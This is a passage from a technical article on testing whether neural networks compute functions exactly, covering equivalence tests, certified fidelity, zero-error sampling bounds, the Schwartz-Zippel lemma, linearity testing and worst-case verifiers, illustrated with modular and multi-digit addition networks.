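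The choice of bound can decide the result. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) applies equivalence tests to ten pairs of language models that differ in how they distribute their input among specialised subnetworks. Five of the ten pairs count as equivalent with a bound of 0.02 on the difference in loss, and all ten do with a bound of 0.03. Reporting both results, as this paper does, lets readers apply their own standard.

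A tester who picks the bound after seeing the data can always pass, since every finite interval fits inside some bound. In the invented example, the smallest bound that passes is just over 0.012, so a tester who had seen the interval could choose 0.013. The data would support the statement "the mean residual is below 0.013" as well as before, but they could not have counted against the claim of closeness, because the tester would have chosen a larger bound if the interval had been wider.

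Two recent papers avoid this problem by reporting the smallest passing bound as a measurement, without declaring equivalence. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) studies whether language models can report on their own computation. With more than 11,000 paired trials, even a negligible effect would be significantly different from chance, so the paper reports the largest effect the data still permit. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), a study of language models that grade text, calls such figures "exclusion bounds". In one of its replications, with 33 cases, the estimated effect was only −0.08 standard deviations, but the data could rule out only effects of 0.43 or larger, so the paper treats the result as inconclusive. Readers can compare an exclusion bound with whatever tolerance they consider reasonable.

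### An equivalence test with the hypotheses reversed

A test can be called an "equivalence test" without having a large deviation as its null hypothesis. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to bring formal tests to interpretability. It examined six circuits, which are small parts of a network that supposedly perform a task on their own. Four came from earlier research on trained transformers. The other two came from networks that a compiler had built from a known program, so the correct circuit was known in advance.

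For each input, they compared the circuit's score on the task with the full model's. The null hypothesis of their equivalence test is that the circuit does better than the model on between 40 and 60 per cent of inputs. Equivalence is thus the null hypothesis, and a circuit passes when the test fails to reject it. (The text makes this clear, but the caption of the main results table gives the ticks the opposite meaning.)

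This arrangement makes a circuit more likely to pass when the sample is small. With six inputs or fewer, no possible outcome gives a p-value below 0.05, so every circuit passes. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they want to retain the null hypothesis in this test, and that they did not study how often the test misses a real difference. In a standard equivalence test, the null hypothesis would be that the proportion lies outside the range from 40 to 60 per cent. A circuit whose true proportion was exactly half would then need about 270 inputs to have a 90 per cent chance of passing.

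The reversal does not weaken the negative results. All four circuits from trained models failed the test, doing better than the full model on only 3, 7, 10 and 24 per cent of inputs. Because the test assumed a match unless the data showed otherwise, these failures are good evidence that the circuits do not match their models.

Counting wins is also a poor measure of closeness. A circuit that falls short of the model by a millionth on every input fails, while one that is far ahead on half the inputs and far behind on the other half passes. A perfect circuit gives no wins to count, because it always ties with the model. This is true of the two compiled circuits, so Shi and colleagues could not apply the test to them and counted them as equivalent by design.

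### Certified interventional fidelity

A newer method, presented in *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026), puts the burden of proof on the claim of closeness. It is for experiments that change something inside a network and measure the effect. The experimenter first specifies a distribution of inputs, a distribution of interventions and a score between 0 and 1. The method then computes a confidence interval for the mean score over both distributions and certifies a claim such as "fidelity is at least 0.90" when the whole interval lies above 0.90.

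With an ordinary equivalence test, a tester who keeps adding inputs until the interval fits inside the bound will get false passes more than 5 per cent of the time. Asiaee avoids this by using confidence sequences, which are intervals that remain valid however often the tester looks at them. One version depends only on the number of tests and the range of the scores. The other tests each possible value of the mean by betting against it, and rules that value out once the bets have multiplied the initial stake by 20. This version narrows much faster when the scores vary little.

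In the first experiment, Asiaee trained a network to recognise handwritten digits and made reduced versions that kept 64, 128 or 256 of the 512 hidden units in one layer. Each test runs two images, replaces some of the retained units' values in one run with their values from the other, makes the corresponding replacement in the full network, and checks whether the two networks give the same answer. Fidelity is the proportion of tests in which they agree. The best reduced version kept the 256 units whose values varied most.

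| Chance of swapping each unit | Estimated fidelity of the best version | Tests needed to certify at least 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.990 | 64 |
| 0.5 | 0.689 | Not certified in 5,000 |

The reduced network is the same in both rows, and only the interventions differ, so a certificate of fidelity means little unless we know which interventions it covers. The number of tests needed also depends on the type of interval. The simpler sequence needed 1,141 tests to reach the result that the other interval reached with 64.

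The second experiment used GPT-2 Small, an early language model, on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the model should continue with "Mary". Asiaee ran the model on an altered prompt while restoring the activity of selected attention heads from the original one. The score is the share of the original behaviour that this recovers, clipped to the range 0 to 1. A circuit of 13 heads had an estimated mean recovery of 0.972, and the betting method certified a mean of at least 0.95 after 357 samples. A circuit of only three heads had an estimated mean of 0.964 and reached the same certificate after 840 samples. We cannot tell from the certificate alone which of the two circuits describes the mechanism. Asiaee notes more generally that the method reliably estimates a chosen quantity but does not establish that the explanation behind it captures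 the causal structure.

The intervals bound only the average recovery, so a mean of 0.95 is compatible with no recovery at all on one prompt in twenty. More tests can bring the interval as close to 1 as desired, but no finite number can certify a fidelity of exactly 1. As a check, Asiaee applied the method to a "reduced" network with nothing removed, which agreed with the original in every test. It still took 64 tests to certify a fidelity of at least 0.90 and 125 to certify at least 0.95.

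Sampling the inputs would be pointless for the network that adds modulo 113. The simplest fixed-sample interval in Asiaee's paper needs 18,445 random tests to estimate a mean score to within 0.01, but the whole table has only 12,769 pairs. Nobody can test every intervention, however, because there are 2⁵¹² ways to choose which of the 512 hidden units to swap. For claims about how the network behaves under such changes, a certified average may be the best result available.

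### Samples with no errors

A test of closeness also works for the claim that every answer is right, with the error rate replacing the mean residual. The null hypothesis is that the error rate is at least some bound p, and a random sample with no mistakes is evidence against it.

If the draws are independent and the error rate is p, the chance of n correct answers in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper limit is the value of p that makes this chance 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 = −2.996, and for small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p. The limit is therefore about 3/n, which shrinks as n grows but never reaches zero. After 300 correct answers in a row, the error rate is probably below 1 per cent, and after 3,000, below 0.1 per cent.

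A finite table makes a stronger conclusion possible, because errors come in whole numbers. With N pairs in the table, K of them wrong, and n checked without repeats, the chance of missing every wrong pair is

(1 − n/N) × (1 − n/(N − 1)) × … × (1 − n/(N − K + 1)).

Each factor is the chance that one more wrong pair is among those left unchecked. With a single wrong pair, the product is just the first factor, 1 − n/N, which falls to 0.05 when n is 95 per cent of N. For 12,769 pairs, that is 12,131 checks, the same number that a Bayes factor of 20 to 1 required. An error rate of at least 1 per cent means at least 128 wrong pairs, and the product of 128 factors drops below 0.05 at n = 294.

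| Wrong pairs to exclude | Clean checks needed | Share of the table |
|---|---|---|
| 128 or more (1 per cent) | 294 | 2.3 per cent |
| 13 or more (0.1 per cent) | 2,627 | 20.6 per cent |
| 2 or more | 9,914 | 77.6 per cent |
| 1 or more | 12,131 | 95.0 per cent |

The last row tests an exact claim. This is possible because the number of errors can't fall between zero and one, whereas a mean residual can be arbitrarily close to zero without being zero. But the test takes 95 per cent as much work as checking the whole table and still has a 5 per cent risk of missing a single error, so there is hardly ever a reason not to check the rest.

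Errors this rare occur in trained networks. Two of the networks in *NCPU* (2026) learned to add 8-bit binary numbers and were run on all 65,536 pairs. The first failed on 7 pairs and the second on 6. A test on 10,000 random pairs would have had about a 31 per cent chance of missing all the first network's errors and a 37 per cent chance of missing all the second's.

### Ten-digit addition

For larger numbers, nobody can test every pair. AdderBoard, a public leaderboard that Papailiopoulos maintains, ranks the smallest transformers that can add two numbers of up to ten digits. It tests them on 10,000 random pairs and ten edge cases, and many entries are listed at 100 per cent accuracy. In *MicroAdder*, Zarechnev and the AI model Claude (2026) describe a trained transformer with 57 adjustable numbers that gets all 10,010 sums right, and they call its addition perfect. In *Infinity Machine*,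 Ganesan (2026) reports the same score for a transformer with five adjustable numbers.

If a network answers 10,000 random pairs correctly, the 95 per cent upper limit on its error rate is 3/10,000, or 0.03 per cent, so it could still be wrong on as many as 3 × 10¹⁶ of the 10²⁰ possible pairs. This limit is valid only if the network was not chosen using those 10,000 pairs. The test script is public and always draws the same pairs, so an entrant can run it on many candidates and submit one that passes.

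The limit also doesn't apply to particular kinds of input. The hardest sums are those in which a carry travels the whole length of the number, as in 9,999,999,999 + 1. This happens when the last digits add up to at least 10 (probability 0.45) and each of the other nine pairs of digits adds up to exactly 9 (probability 0.1 each). The combined probability is 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰. That amounts to 45 billion sums, but the chance that 10,000 random draws include any of them is about 1 in 220,000, so a network that got them all wrong would almost certainly pass the random part of the test.

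The AdderBoard test includes long carries among its ten edge cases for this reason, and Zarechnev and Claude added extra long carries to their training data. A tester could also draw a separate random sample from the hard cases. Three hundred error-free checks on full-length carries would limit the error rate among them to about 1 per cent. But this works only for the kinds of hard cases the tester has thought of.

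Trained networks do not always fail in such predictable places. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis (2026), in *Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization*, trained transformers to judge whether a proposed sum of two binary numbers is correct, with 150 networks for each of three number lengths. Each network had to pass two checks without error, and each check used up to 20,000 pairs of numbers. On a large set of held-out pairs, 1 of the 150 networks for 8-bit numbers still made mistakes, as did 10 of those for 10-bit numbers and 44 of those for 12-bit numbers. The faulty 10-bit networks made a median of five errors each, and no two of them failed on the same input. A 95 per cent chance of exposing all ten would require a random sample of 3,010,601 examples, about 96 per cent of the held-out set.

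They also prove that this difficulty can be extreme. Their proof for addition uses a circuit of two simple threshold gates that correctly checks proposed sums of n-bit numbers. Adding one more gate can make the circuit accept any proposed sum when the first number has one particular value, while leaving it correct everywhere else. The first number has 2ⁿ possible values, so there are 2ⁿ of these faulty circuits. Each is wrong on different inputs, so a single example can expose at most one of them, and ruling them all out takes at least 2ⁿ examples, however the tester chooses them.

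The proof depends on allowing circuits that are wrong in one small region and right everywhere else. Some equations cannot fail in this way. For example, two different polynomials of low degree must disagree on most inputs from a large enough set, so a few random checks are enough to tell them apart.

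## When random checks can establish an identity

A few random checks can establish an exact identity if the tester already knows that the function belongs to a suitable class. The standard example is polynomial identity testing, in which the tester has to decide whether two polynomials are the same and can evaluate them at any points but cannot see their coefficients. A polynomial is a sum of terms such as 3x²y. The degree of a term is the sum of its exponents, here 2 + 1 = 3, and the degree of a polynomial is the highest degree of its terms.

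### The Schwartz-Zippel lemma

Let p and q be different polynomials of degree at most d, and let S be a finite set of |S| numbers. If the tester draws a value for each variable independently and at random from S, p and q agree with probability at most d/|S|. The numbers can be fractions, real numbers or residues modulo a prime.

Smith (2024), in *The Schwartz-Zippel Lemma*, proves this by induction on the number of variables. The difference g = p − q is a polynomial of degree at most d with at least one nonzero coefficient, and p and q agree exactly where g is zero. With one variable, g has at most d roots, so at most d of the |S| values make it zero.

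With more variables, we group the terms of g by their power of the first variable, x₁. Let i be the highest power that occurs. Its coefficient is a nonzero polynomial h in the other variables, of degree at most d − i. We draw the other variables first. By the lemma for one fewer variable, h is zero with probability at most (d − i)/|S|. If h isn't zero, g is then a polynomial of degree i in x₁ alone, and drawing x₁ makes it zero with probability at most i/|S|. The probability that g is zero is therefore at most the sum of these two bounds, d/|S|.

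Lipton (2009), in *The Curious History of the Schwartz-Zippel Lemma*, recalls that he and Richard DeMillo published a slightly weaker version of the lemma in 1978 for people who test programs. They wanted to avoid the (d + 1)ⁿ evaluations that a method with fixed points can need for n variables, each with exponents up to d. For 10 variables with exponents up to 2, that is 3¹⁰ = 59,049 evaluations. The total degree is then at most 20, so one random check with values drawn from 2,000 numbers misses a difference with probability at most 1 in 100. Three independent checks all miss it with probability at most one in a million.

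This probability comes entirely from the tester's own draws, and it holds for any two different polynomials that are fixed before the draws. Unlike an equivalence test, the method needs no tolerance. The tester can conclude that p equals q exactly, with a small stated risk of being wrong.

### The modular case

A function f from pairs modulo 113 to residues modulo 113 is linear if f(a, b) = ua + vb for some fixed u and v. Addition is the case u = v = 1. If f is linear but is not addition, it differs from addition by (u − 1)a + (v − 1)b, where at least one coefficient is nonzero. If the first is nonzero, each value of b has exactly one value of a that makes the difference zero, because 113 is prime. If the second is nonzero, the same argument works with a and b swapped. So f agrees with addition on exactly 113 of the 12,769 pairs, or 1/113 of them. Subtraction, for example, agrees with addition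 only where b = 0.

Three independent random checks therefore miss the difference with probability (1/113)³, about 7 in 10 million. A tester who knows nothing about f needs 12,131 checks to reduce the risk of missing a single wrong pair to 5 per cent.

For linear functions, two well-chosen checks are even better than random ones, because the values f(1, 0) = u and f(0, 1) = v determine the function completely. Random checks are more useful for larger classes of functions. The table shows how quickly the guarantee weakens as the permitted degree rises.

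| Highest degree f can have | Largest share of pairs on which a wrong f agrees with a + b | Random checks for a risk below one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9% | 3 |
| 10 | 8.8% | 6 |
| 56 | 49.6% | 20 |
| 112 | 99.1% | 1,555 |
| 224 | All but one pair | All 12,769 pairs, without repeats |

The last row covers every possible function, because any table of residues modulo 113 is a polynomial of degree at most 224. Knowing that f is a polynomial therefore doesn't rule out any function unless there is also a limit on its degree. For example, by Fermat's little theorem, x¹¹² equals 1 modulo 113 unless x is 0, so the polynomial (1 − (a − 3)¹¹²)(1 − (b − 6)¹¹²) is 1 at the pair (3, 6) and 0 everywhere else. Adding it to a + b produces a polynomial that differs from a + b only at that pair.

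### Testing for linearity

If nobody can guarantee that f is linear, a tester might try to check linearity by sampling too. Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld published a test for this in 1993. Each round draws two inputs, x and y, at random and checks whether f(x) + f(y) = f(x + y). Here each input is a pair, and pairs are added coordinate by coordinate. With x = (3, 6) and y = (50, 100), a correct network outputs 9 and 37, and for the sum (53, 106) it outputs 46, so the round passes.

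A linear function passes every round. Goldreich (2016) proves in *Lecture Notes on Linearity (Group Homomorphism) Testing* that if f differs from every linear function on at least a share δ of the inputs, a round fails with probability at least the smaller of δ/2 and 1/6. He also gives the bound 3δ − 6δ², which is stronger for small δ. It is then close to 3δ because any of the three values a round checks can be wrong.

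Suppose a network passes 1,000 rounds without a failure. At the 95 per cent confidence level, the simpler bound implies that it agrees with some linear function on all but at most 76 pairs, and the sharper one reduces this to 12. The test therefore supports only closeness to a linear function, and establishing equality would take an impractical number of rounds. A function with one wrong pair fails about 3 rounds in 12,769. Detecting that error with 95 per cent probability takes about 12,750 rounds, or some 38,000 evaluations, which is three times the number of entries in the table. In general, the number of evaluations grows in proportion to 1/δ. *Homomorphism Testing with Resilience to Online Manipulations* (2025) extends this rule to data that an adversary corrupts during the test.

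Subtraction also passes every round of the test, so the test doesn't show which linear function f is close to. *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs* (Warmbrand, 2003) describes how Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld addressed this with a second test, which checks whether the output goes up by the right amount when an input goes up by 1. Comparing f with a + b on three random pairs would also work. If f differs from a linear function other than a + b on at most 12 pairs, it passes all three comparisons with probability below one in a million.

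Modular addition doesn't need the linearity test, because the right answers are easy to compute, and 2,627 comparisons with them with no mismatches are enough to rule out 13 or more wrong pairs. The linearity test is useful when nobody can supply the right answers, because it compares a program's outputs only with one another.

### Self-correction

If a function is close to linear, the correct linear values can be recovered from it, even at inputs where it is wrong. Suppose f agrees with a linear function g on all but a small share ε of inputs. To find g(x), one can draw a random r and compute f(x + r) − f(r). If both values are right, the result is g(x + r) − g(r) = g(x). For any fixed x, x + r and r are each equally likely to be any input, so each value is wrong with probability ε, and the result is right with probability at least 1 − 2ε. Repeating this with fresh values of r and taking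 the most common result makes an error very unlikely.

Suppose a network adds correctly except that it answers 10 for (3, 6). With r = (50, 100), the calculation is 46 − 37 = 9, which is right. Only two of the 12,769 possible values of r use the faulty entry: r = (0, 0) gives 10 and r = (3, 6) gives 8. All the others give 9. The original algorithm, as Warmbrand presents it, tolerates an error rate of up to 1/8 and needs 12 ln(1/β) votes to reduce the risk of a wrong result to β. For a risk of one in a million, that is 166 votes.

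The corrected program is right on every input with high probability, but it consists of the network plus a voting procedure. The network alone still outputs 10 for (3, 6), so the claim that it adds correctly on every pair is still false. The voting procedure also has to add modulo 113 itself to form x + r, so it already performs the operation it is supposed to correct. Warmbrand therefore requires f to be much harder to compute than the additions around it. Multiplication modulo 113 is a better candidate. The procedure randomly splits a into a₁ + a₂ and b into b₁ + b₂, uses the network to compute the four products a₁b₁, a₁b₂, a₂b₁ and a₂b₂, and adds them. If the network is wrong on at most 1/16 of pairs, all four products are right at least three quarters of the time.

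The same votes explain why the linearity theorem holds. Let ρ be the probability that a round fails, and suppose it is below 1/6. Let φ(x) be the most common value of f(x + r) − f(r) over all r. Goldreich shows that φ differs from f on at most a share 2ρ of inputs, and that for every x at least a share 1 − 2ρ of the votes go to φ(x). Now fix any x and y and consider three equations:

φ(x) = f(x + r) − f(r),

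φ(y) = f(r) − f(r − y),

φ(x + y) = f(x + r) − f(r − y).

Each of the three equations fails for at most a fraction 2ρ of the values of r, which is less than a third, so at least one r satisfies all three. Adding the first two then gives φ(x) + φ(y) = φ(x + y). Since r no longer appears, this equation holds for all x and y. Here a statement about probabilities implies an exact identity, but the identity holds for the corrected function φ, and f is only close to φ.

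Random checks can show that a function is close to linear only if its failure rate is low. *Linearity Testing in Characteristic Two* gives an example by Coppersmith that works for any modulus divisible by 3. With modulus 9, the function rounds each number to the nearest multiple of 3, so that 2, 3 and 4 all become 3. It fails only 2 rounds in 9, yet it disagrees with every linear function on two thirds of the inputs. *Non-Abelian Homomorphism Testing, and Distributions Close to their Self-Convolutions* proves that 2/9 is the exact threshold for finite groups in general, so any function that fails less often than that is close to a linear one.

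### Where a guarantee could come from

Software testing has the same problem. Budd, DeMillo and colleagues (1980), in *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation*, note that a finite set of tests can prove a program correct only if the possible alternatives to that program are limited. One class they study contains programs that only take lists apart and reassemble the pieces, with no wasted steps. If two such programs agree on a single input whose elements are all different, they agree on every input, because each piece of the output can be traced to its place in the input. For programs in general, they assume that a program is either correct or differs only slightly from a correct one, which they call the "competent programmer hypothesis".

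No comparable limit applies to a trained network. Training lowers the loss on the training pairs, and a network of the same design can also store a table that contains errors. In *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026), the weights of two-layer ReLU networks trained on heavily mislabelled sums largely kept the phase pattern that addition requires, but the networks computed a very different function and got only 0.40 per cent of answers right. Idealised networks built from those phases got 95.8 per cent right.

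Theories of training do not provide the guarantee either. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) notes that although waves can represent modular addition, training need not produce them. He, Wang and colleagues explain how weight decay prunes the frequencies that a network doesn't use, but this pruning brings them close to zero rather than exactly to zero.

A guarantee can come from the network's design, however. *Grokking modular arithmetic* (Gromov, 2023) studies a two-layer network that squares its hidden values instead of applying ReLU. Whatever its weights are, each logit is a polynomial of degree at most 2 in the input values. For modulus 113, the input is two one-hot vectors joined end to end, so it has 226 values. To test whether a simplified version of such a network has exactly the same logits, one can set all 226 values to random whole numbers from a set of 2,000 and run both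 networks in exact arithmetic. If a logit differs as a polynomial, the chance of missing this is at most 2/2,000 with one check and at most one in a million with two. If the polynomials are equal, so are the logits on all 12,769 input pairs.

The check needs random numbers because degree 2 is no restriction on one-hot inputs alone. The product of position 3 in the first vector and position 6 in the second is 1 for the pair (3, 6) and 0 for every other pair, so a sum of such products can store any table. A failed check does not show that the two networks differ on the table, since two quadratic polynomials can agree on every one-hot input and differ elsewhere. The lemma also does not directly cover the claim that every answer is right. That claim requires the margin to be positive for every pair, which is an inequality, and a quadratic margin can be positive on every pair but one.

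An exact limit on the frequencies would help even if the tester used only one-hot inputs. Suppose someone proved that a logit is a weighted sum of products of a wave in a and a wave in b, each taken from the five key frequencies or a constant. The cosines, sines and constant give 11 waves for each input, so the whole table has 121 coefficients. A theorem of Nikolai Chebotarev implies that, because 113 is prime, a combination of these 11 waves is zero for at most 10 of the 113 inputs unless it is zero for all of them. Applying this first to a and then to b shows that two different logits of this kind differ on at least 103 × 103 = 10,609 pairs. They agree on at most 17 per cent of the table, so the chance that eight random checks would all miss the difference is less than one in a million.

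The stored weights of a trained network cannot meet this condition exactly, because they are fractions. By the same algebraic symmetry that rules out a five-frequency formula for the printed logits, a list of 113 fractions that contains one of the 56 frequencies contains all of them. *Grokking Modular Polynomials* (2024) describes trained weights as only "qualitatively similar" to a solution with one exact frequency per hidden unit. ReLU adds further frequencies. It cuts off the negative half of a wave, which creates multiples of the wave's frequency, whereas squaring the wave would create only a constant and the doubled frequency. A researcher could prove the frequency limit for an idealised copy of the network, with exact waves for weights and squaring in place of ReLU. Applying the result to the trained network would then require a bound on how far the two networks can differ on any input.

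## From average error to worst-case error

A bound of that kind has to hold for the worst input, but the percentage of variance explained is an average. It compares the sum of the squared residuals with the sum of the squared deviations of the logits from their mean, both taken over all 113³ = 1,442,897 logits. If the formula leaves 5 per cent of the variance unexplained, as in the network of Nanda and colleagues, the squared residuals add up to about 72,145 times the variance of the logits (0.05 × 1,442,897).

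The percentage does not depend on how this total is spread across the logits. If the total were spread equally, every residual would be about 0.22 standard deviations. But nearly all of it could fall on a single logit. The formula would then be off by about 269 standard deviations (√72,145) on that logit and fit the other 1,442,896 almost perfectly.

### When approximate logits give exact answers

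A residual affects the network's answer only if it changes which logit is highest. Suppose the ideal logits for some pair have a margin of m, and no residual for that pair is larger than E in absolute value. At worst, the network's logit is E too low for the right answer and E too high for the answer with the second-highest ideal logit. The network's margin is then m − 2E, so its answer is certainly right if 2E is less than m.

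Claim 1 can therefore be true while claims 2 and 3 are false. As long as the residuals stay below half the margin, the network gets every answer right, even if every logit misses the formula and every wave in the hidden layer is slightly distorted. An approximate formula for the logits can therefore imply that every answer is correct, but only if the approximation holds on every input.

The total squared residual also limits the number of wrong answers. A wrong answer can tie with the right one only if their residuals differ by at least m. The sum of their squares is smallest when each residual covers half of that gap, which gives 2 × (m/2)² = m²/2. So if R is the total squared residual over all inputs, at most R ÷ (m²/2) = 2R/m² answers can be wrong. The same m applies to every pair because the formula depends only on a + b − c.

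With modulus 7 and frequency 1 alone, m is 0.377, so one wrong answer adds at least 0.377²/2 = 0.071 to the total squared error. The squares of the 7³ = 343 ideal logits average ½, so they add up to 171.5, and 0.071 is about 0.04 per cent of that. The average fit therefore guarantees that all 49 answers are correct only if the formula explains more than about 99.96 per cent of the variance.

A mistake can occur at that level. For the inputs 3 and 6, the right answer is 2, which has an ideal logit of 1, while the answer 1 has an ideal logit of 0.623. If the network's logits are 0.19 too low for 2 and 0.19 too high for 1, they are 0.810 and 0.813, and the network outputs 1. If all its other logits are exact, the formula still explains about 99.96 per cent of the variance.

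For modulus 113, the requirement is much stricter because one mistake is a smaller fraction of the total. With the five key frequencies and all coefficients equal to 1, m is about 2.41, and the bound is as follows.

| Variance explained | Most wrong answers possible, out of 12,769 |
|---|---|
| 95% | No limit |
| 99% | About 12,500 |
| 99.9% | 1,243 |
| 99.99% | 124 |
| 99.9999% | 1 |
| 99.99995% | 0 |

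A fit of 95 per cent therefore guarantees nothing about the answers. The network of Nanda and colleagues still answers accurately, presumably because its residuals are spread out. With equal coefficients, an unexplained 5 per cent corresponds to a typical residual of about 0.36, less than a third of the 1.2 at which an answer could become wrong. To guarantee correct answers, a tester would have to find the largest residual. Compact proofs, which derive a network's accuracy from its weights, similarly assume that the unexplained parts reduce accuracy as much as possible.

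A tester can tighten the bound a little by first subtracting each pair's mean residual from its 113 residuals. This removes any shift common to all the logits, which increases the squared residual but cannot change the answer.

### An average that proves every answer right

A different average, the loss, does prove that the network's answers are right. To convert the network's logits to probabilities, one raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by their sum. The cross-entropy loss for a pair is minus the natural logarithm of the right answer's probability, so it is never negative. If any wrong answer has a logit at least as high as the right answer's, the right answer's probability is at most ½, and the loss for that pair is at least ln 2 ≈ 0.693.

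Nanda and colleagues computed the test loss on every pair they had not used for training, about 8,938 in all. The mean was 2.4 × 10⁻⁷, so the total was about 0.002. A single wrong answer would have made the total more than 300 times as large, so the network answers all of these pairs correctly.

The same total also limits the loss on any pair to about 0.0021, so the right answer always has a probability of at least 99.78 per cent and a logit at least 6.1 higher than any other. Rounding would have to shift logits by about 3 to reverse an answer. If the shifts are smaller than that, claim 1 holds for these pairs in both machine and real arithmetic. A mean training loss below 1.8 × 10⁻⁴ would settle the other 3,831 pairs in the same way.

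The total loss can rule out mistakes, while the fraction of variance explained cannot, because a single mistake would add far more to the loss than the entire observed total. With equal coefficients, the squared residuals that remain at 95 per cent explained are large enough to allow about 65,000 mistakes. But a small loss is evidence only for claim 1, because any network with margins this large has a small loss, whatever formula its logits follow.

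The argument also requires the mean to cover every input. If Nanda and colleagues had found the same mean loss on a random sample of 1,000 held-out pairs, it would have proved only those 1,000 answers right. Any of the other 7,938 pairs could still have had a large loss, and the researchers could only have estimated how many did.

### Failures that random tests miss

For larger tasks, we cannot average the error over every input, and a small average error on random inputs can hide systematic failures. The Neural GPU is an early example. *Neural GPUs Learn Algorithms* (Kaiser and Sutskever, 2015) introduced it as a network that could learn procedures such as long binary multiplication from examples. It applies the same layers repeatedly, more times for longer inputs, so it can run on numbers much longer than those in its training data.

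Price, Zaremba and Sutskever (2016), in *Extensions and Limitations of the Neural GPU*, trained Neural GPUs on 20-digit numbers and tested them on much longer ones. The networks for addition got more than 99 per cent of random sums right, even though one wrong digit in a 100-digit number counted as an error. But they failed on sums with long carries. The binary networks typically began to fail when a carry travelled more than 20 places. In random binary numbers, the probability that a carry travels k places is about 2⁻ᵏ, so random tests would rarely reveal this failure. Long carries are even rarer in decimal numbers, where most networks became unreliable on carries longer than 6 digits.

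After long carries were added to the training data, the networks usually handled carries of 20 digits, the longest they could see in training, but not 30. Price and colleagues also trained a decimal network from 1,121 random starting points and measured the carry length at which half the answers were wrong. This length was between 7 and 9 digits for 94 per cent of the networks and at least 33 for 5.5 per cent, with a maximum of 112.

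Multiplication also failed on inputs that few people would have tested. One network that made errors on less than 1 per cent of random 100-digit products got 38 of the 100 products of single-digit numbers wrong when the numbers had many leading zeros. In one published example, the network computed 2 × 2 correctly without the zeros but gave a number more than 50 digits long with them.

Training on difficult cases has worked better in later networks. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, looked for the sums that their early models got wrong, mostly long carries, and added more of them to the training data. Of the 46 small transformers they trained for addition, subtraction or both, 29 made fewer than 10 errors on a million test questions. But there are 10¹⁰ possible questions with five-digit numbers, so an error rate of 9 in a million would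 still mean 90,000 wrong answers. The researchers also derived exact algorithms for addition and subtraction, and they used experiments on the networks' internal parts as evidence that the networks use these algorithms. But a network that makes occasional mistakes in following an exact algorithm is not itself exact.

In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025), the test set has at least 500 sums for each carry length. Models that wrote the last digit first were almost perfect at every length, while accuracy fell to 80 per cent on carries of 20 places for models that wrote the answer in the usual order.

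However, the longest carries are not always the hardest cases. *Shattered Compositionality* (2026) describes networks trained to add numbers of up to three digits. Their accuracy was 99.99 per cent on sums of two numbers with a carry in every column, but 98.03 per cent on sums within 2 of a multiple of 1,000.

The same paper describes a much larger failure in a network that sorts four numbers between 0 and 9999. The network was perfect on random inputs from the training distribution, but its accuracy was below 10 per cent when the four numbers had one, two, three and four digits. Only about one random input in 57,000 has this form, so even total failure on such inputs would barely affect the network's average accuracy. When the numbers differed only in their last digit, its accuracy at comparing that digit was about 70 per cent.

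Some weaknesses depend on how a model receives its input and have little to do with arithmetic. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked several language models to add numbers of 1 to 100 digits and write only the answer. GPT-5 did better when the length of the numbers was a multiple of three. They attribute this to the model receiving digits in groups of three from the left, which makes it easy to misalign two numbers whose last group is incomplete. Many errors in other models came from columns that add up to 9 or 10, where a small error changes whether there is a carry.

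*Learning to Add, Multiply, and Execute Algorithmic Instructions Exactly with Neural Networks* (2025) proves that a group of infinitely wide two-layer networks, trained on suitable examples, learns binary addition exactly with high probability. The proof does not cover ordinary networks of finite width, so a claim that one of them adds exactly needs separate evidence.

### Searching for the worst input

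A tester can also search directly for bad inputs. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024) looks for the inputs on which three published language-model circuits differ most from the full model. Earlier work had mostly judged such circuits by their average match with the full model. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) warns that an overall score can hide failures on individual inputs.

This kind of search can find a large error but cannot show that no larger one exists. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* therefore also calculates how many random inputs a tester needs to bound a high percentile of the error. Even a bound on the 99th percentile does not limit the error on the worst 1 per cent of inputs.

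An upper limit on the worst error requires a proof that covers every input in the set. A program can check the inputs one by one if the set is finite, but not if it is continuous, such as all images within a small distance of a given photograph.

### How verifiers cover a continuous set

Programs called verifiers solve this problem by calculating with whole ranges of values at once. For example, a very small network could take a number x and compute f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x). The claim to verify is that f(x) = x for every x from −1 to 1, so that the residual f(x) − x is always zero.

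The simplest method, interval arithmetic, records the lowest and highest possible values of each part. Both ReLU terms lie between 0 and 1, and −x lies between −1 and 1. The residual is therefore at least 0 − 1 − 1 = −2 and at most 1 − 0 + 1 = 2. These limits are valid but very loose, because the method treats the three parts as independent, although they all depend on the same x and cannot reach their extremes together.

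A better method keeps track of this dependence by writing each part as a multiple of x plus a remainder. On this range, ReLU(x) equals x/2 plus something between 0 and ½, and ReLU(−x) equals −x/2 plus something between 0 and ½. In the residual, the multiples of x cancel:

x/2 − (−x/2) − x = 0.

Only the two remainders are left, and their difference lies between −½ and ½. The limits are now four times as tight.

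Splitting the range at zero removes the remaining uncertainty. If x is at least 0, ReLU(x) is x and ReLU(−x) is 0, so the residual is x − 0 − x = 0. If x is at most 0, ReLU(x) is 0 and ReLU(−x) is −x, so the residual is 0 − (−x) − x = 0. The two cases cover the whole range, so a verifier can prove that the worst-case error is exactly zero without testing any of the infinitely many inputs.

A larger network can have too many cases to check one by one. If 512 hidden units can each be on or off, there are up to 2⁵¹² combinations. Verifiers therefore split into cases only where the limits are still too loose, an approach called branch and bound. A verifier can end with a proof or a counterexample. If it runs out of time, it gives no result, and the claim may still be true.

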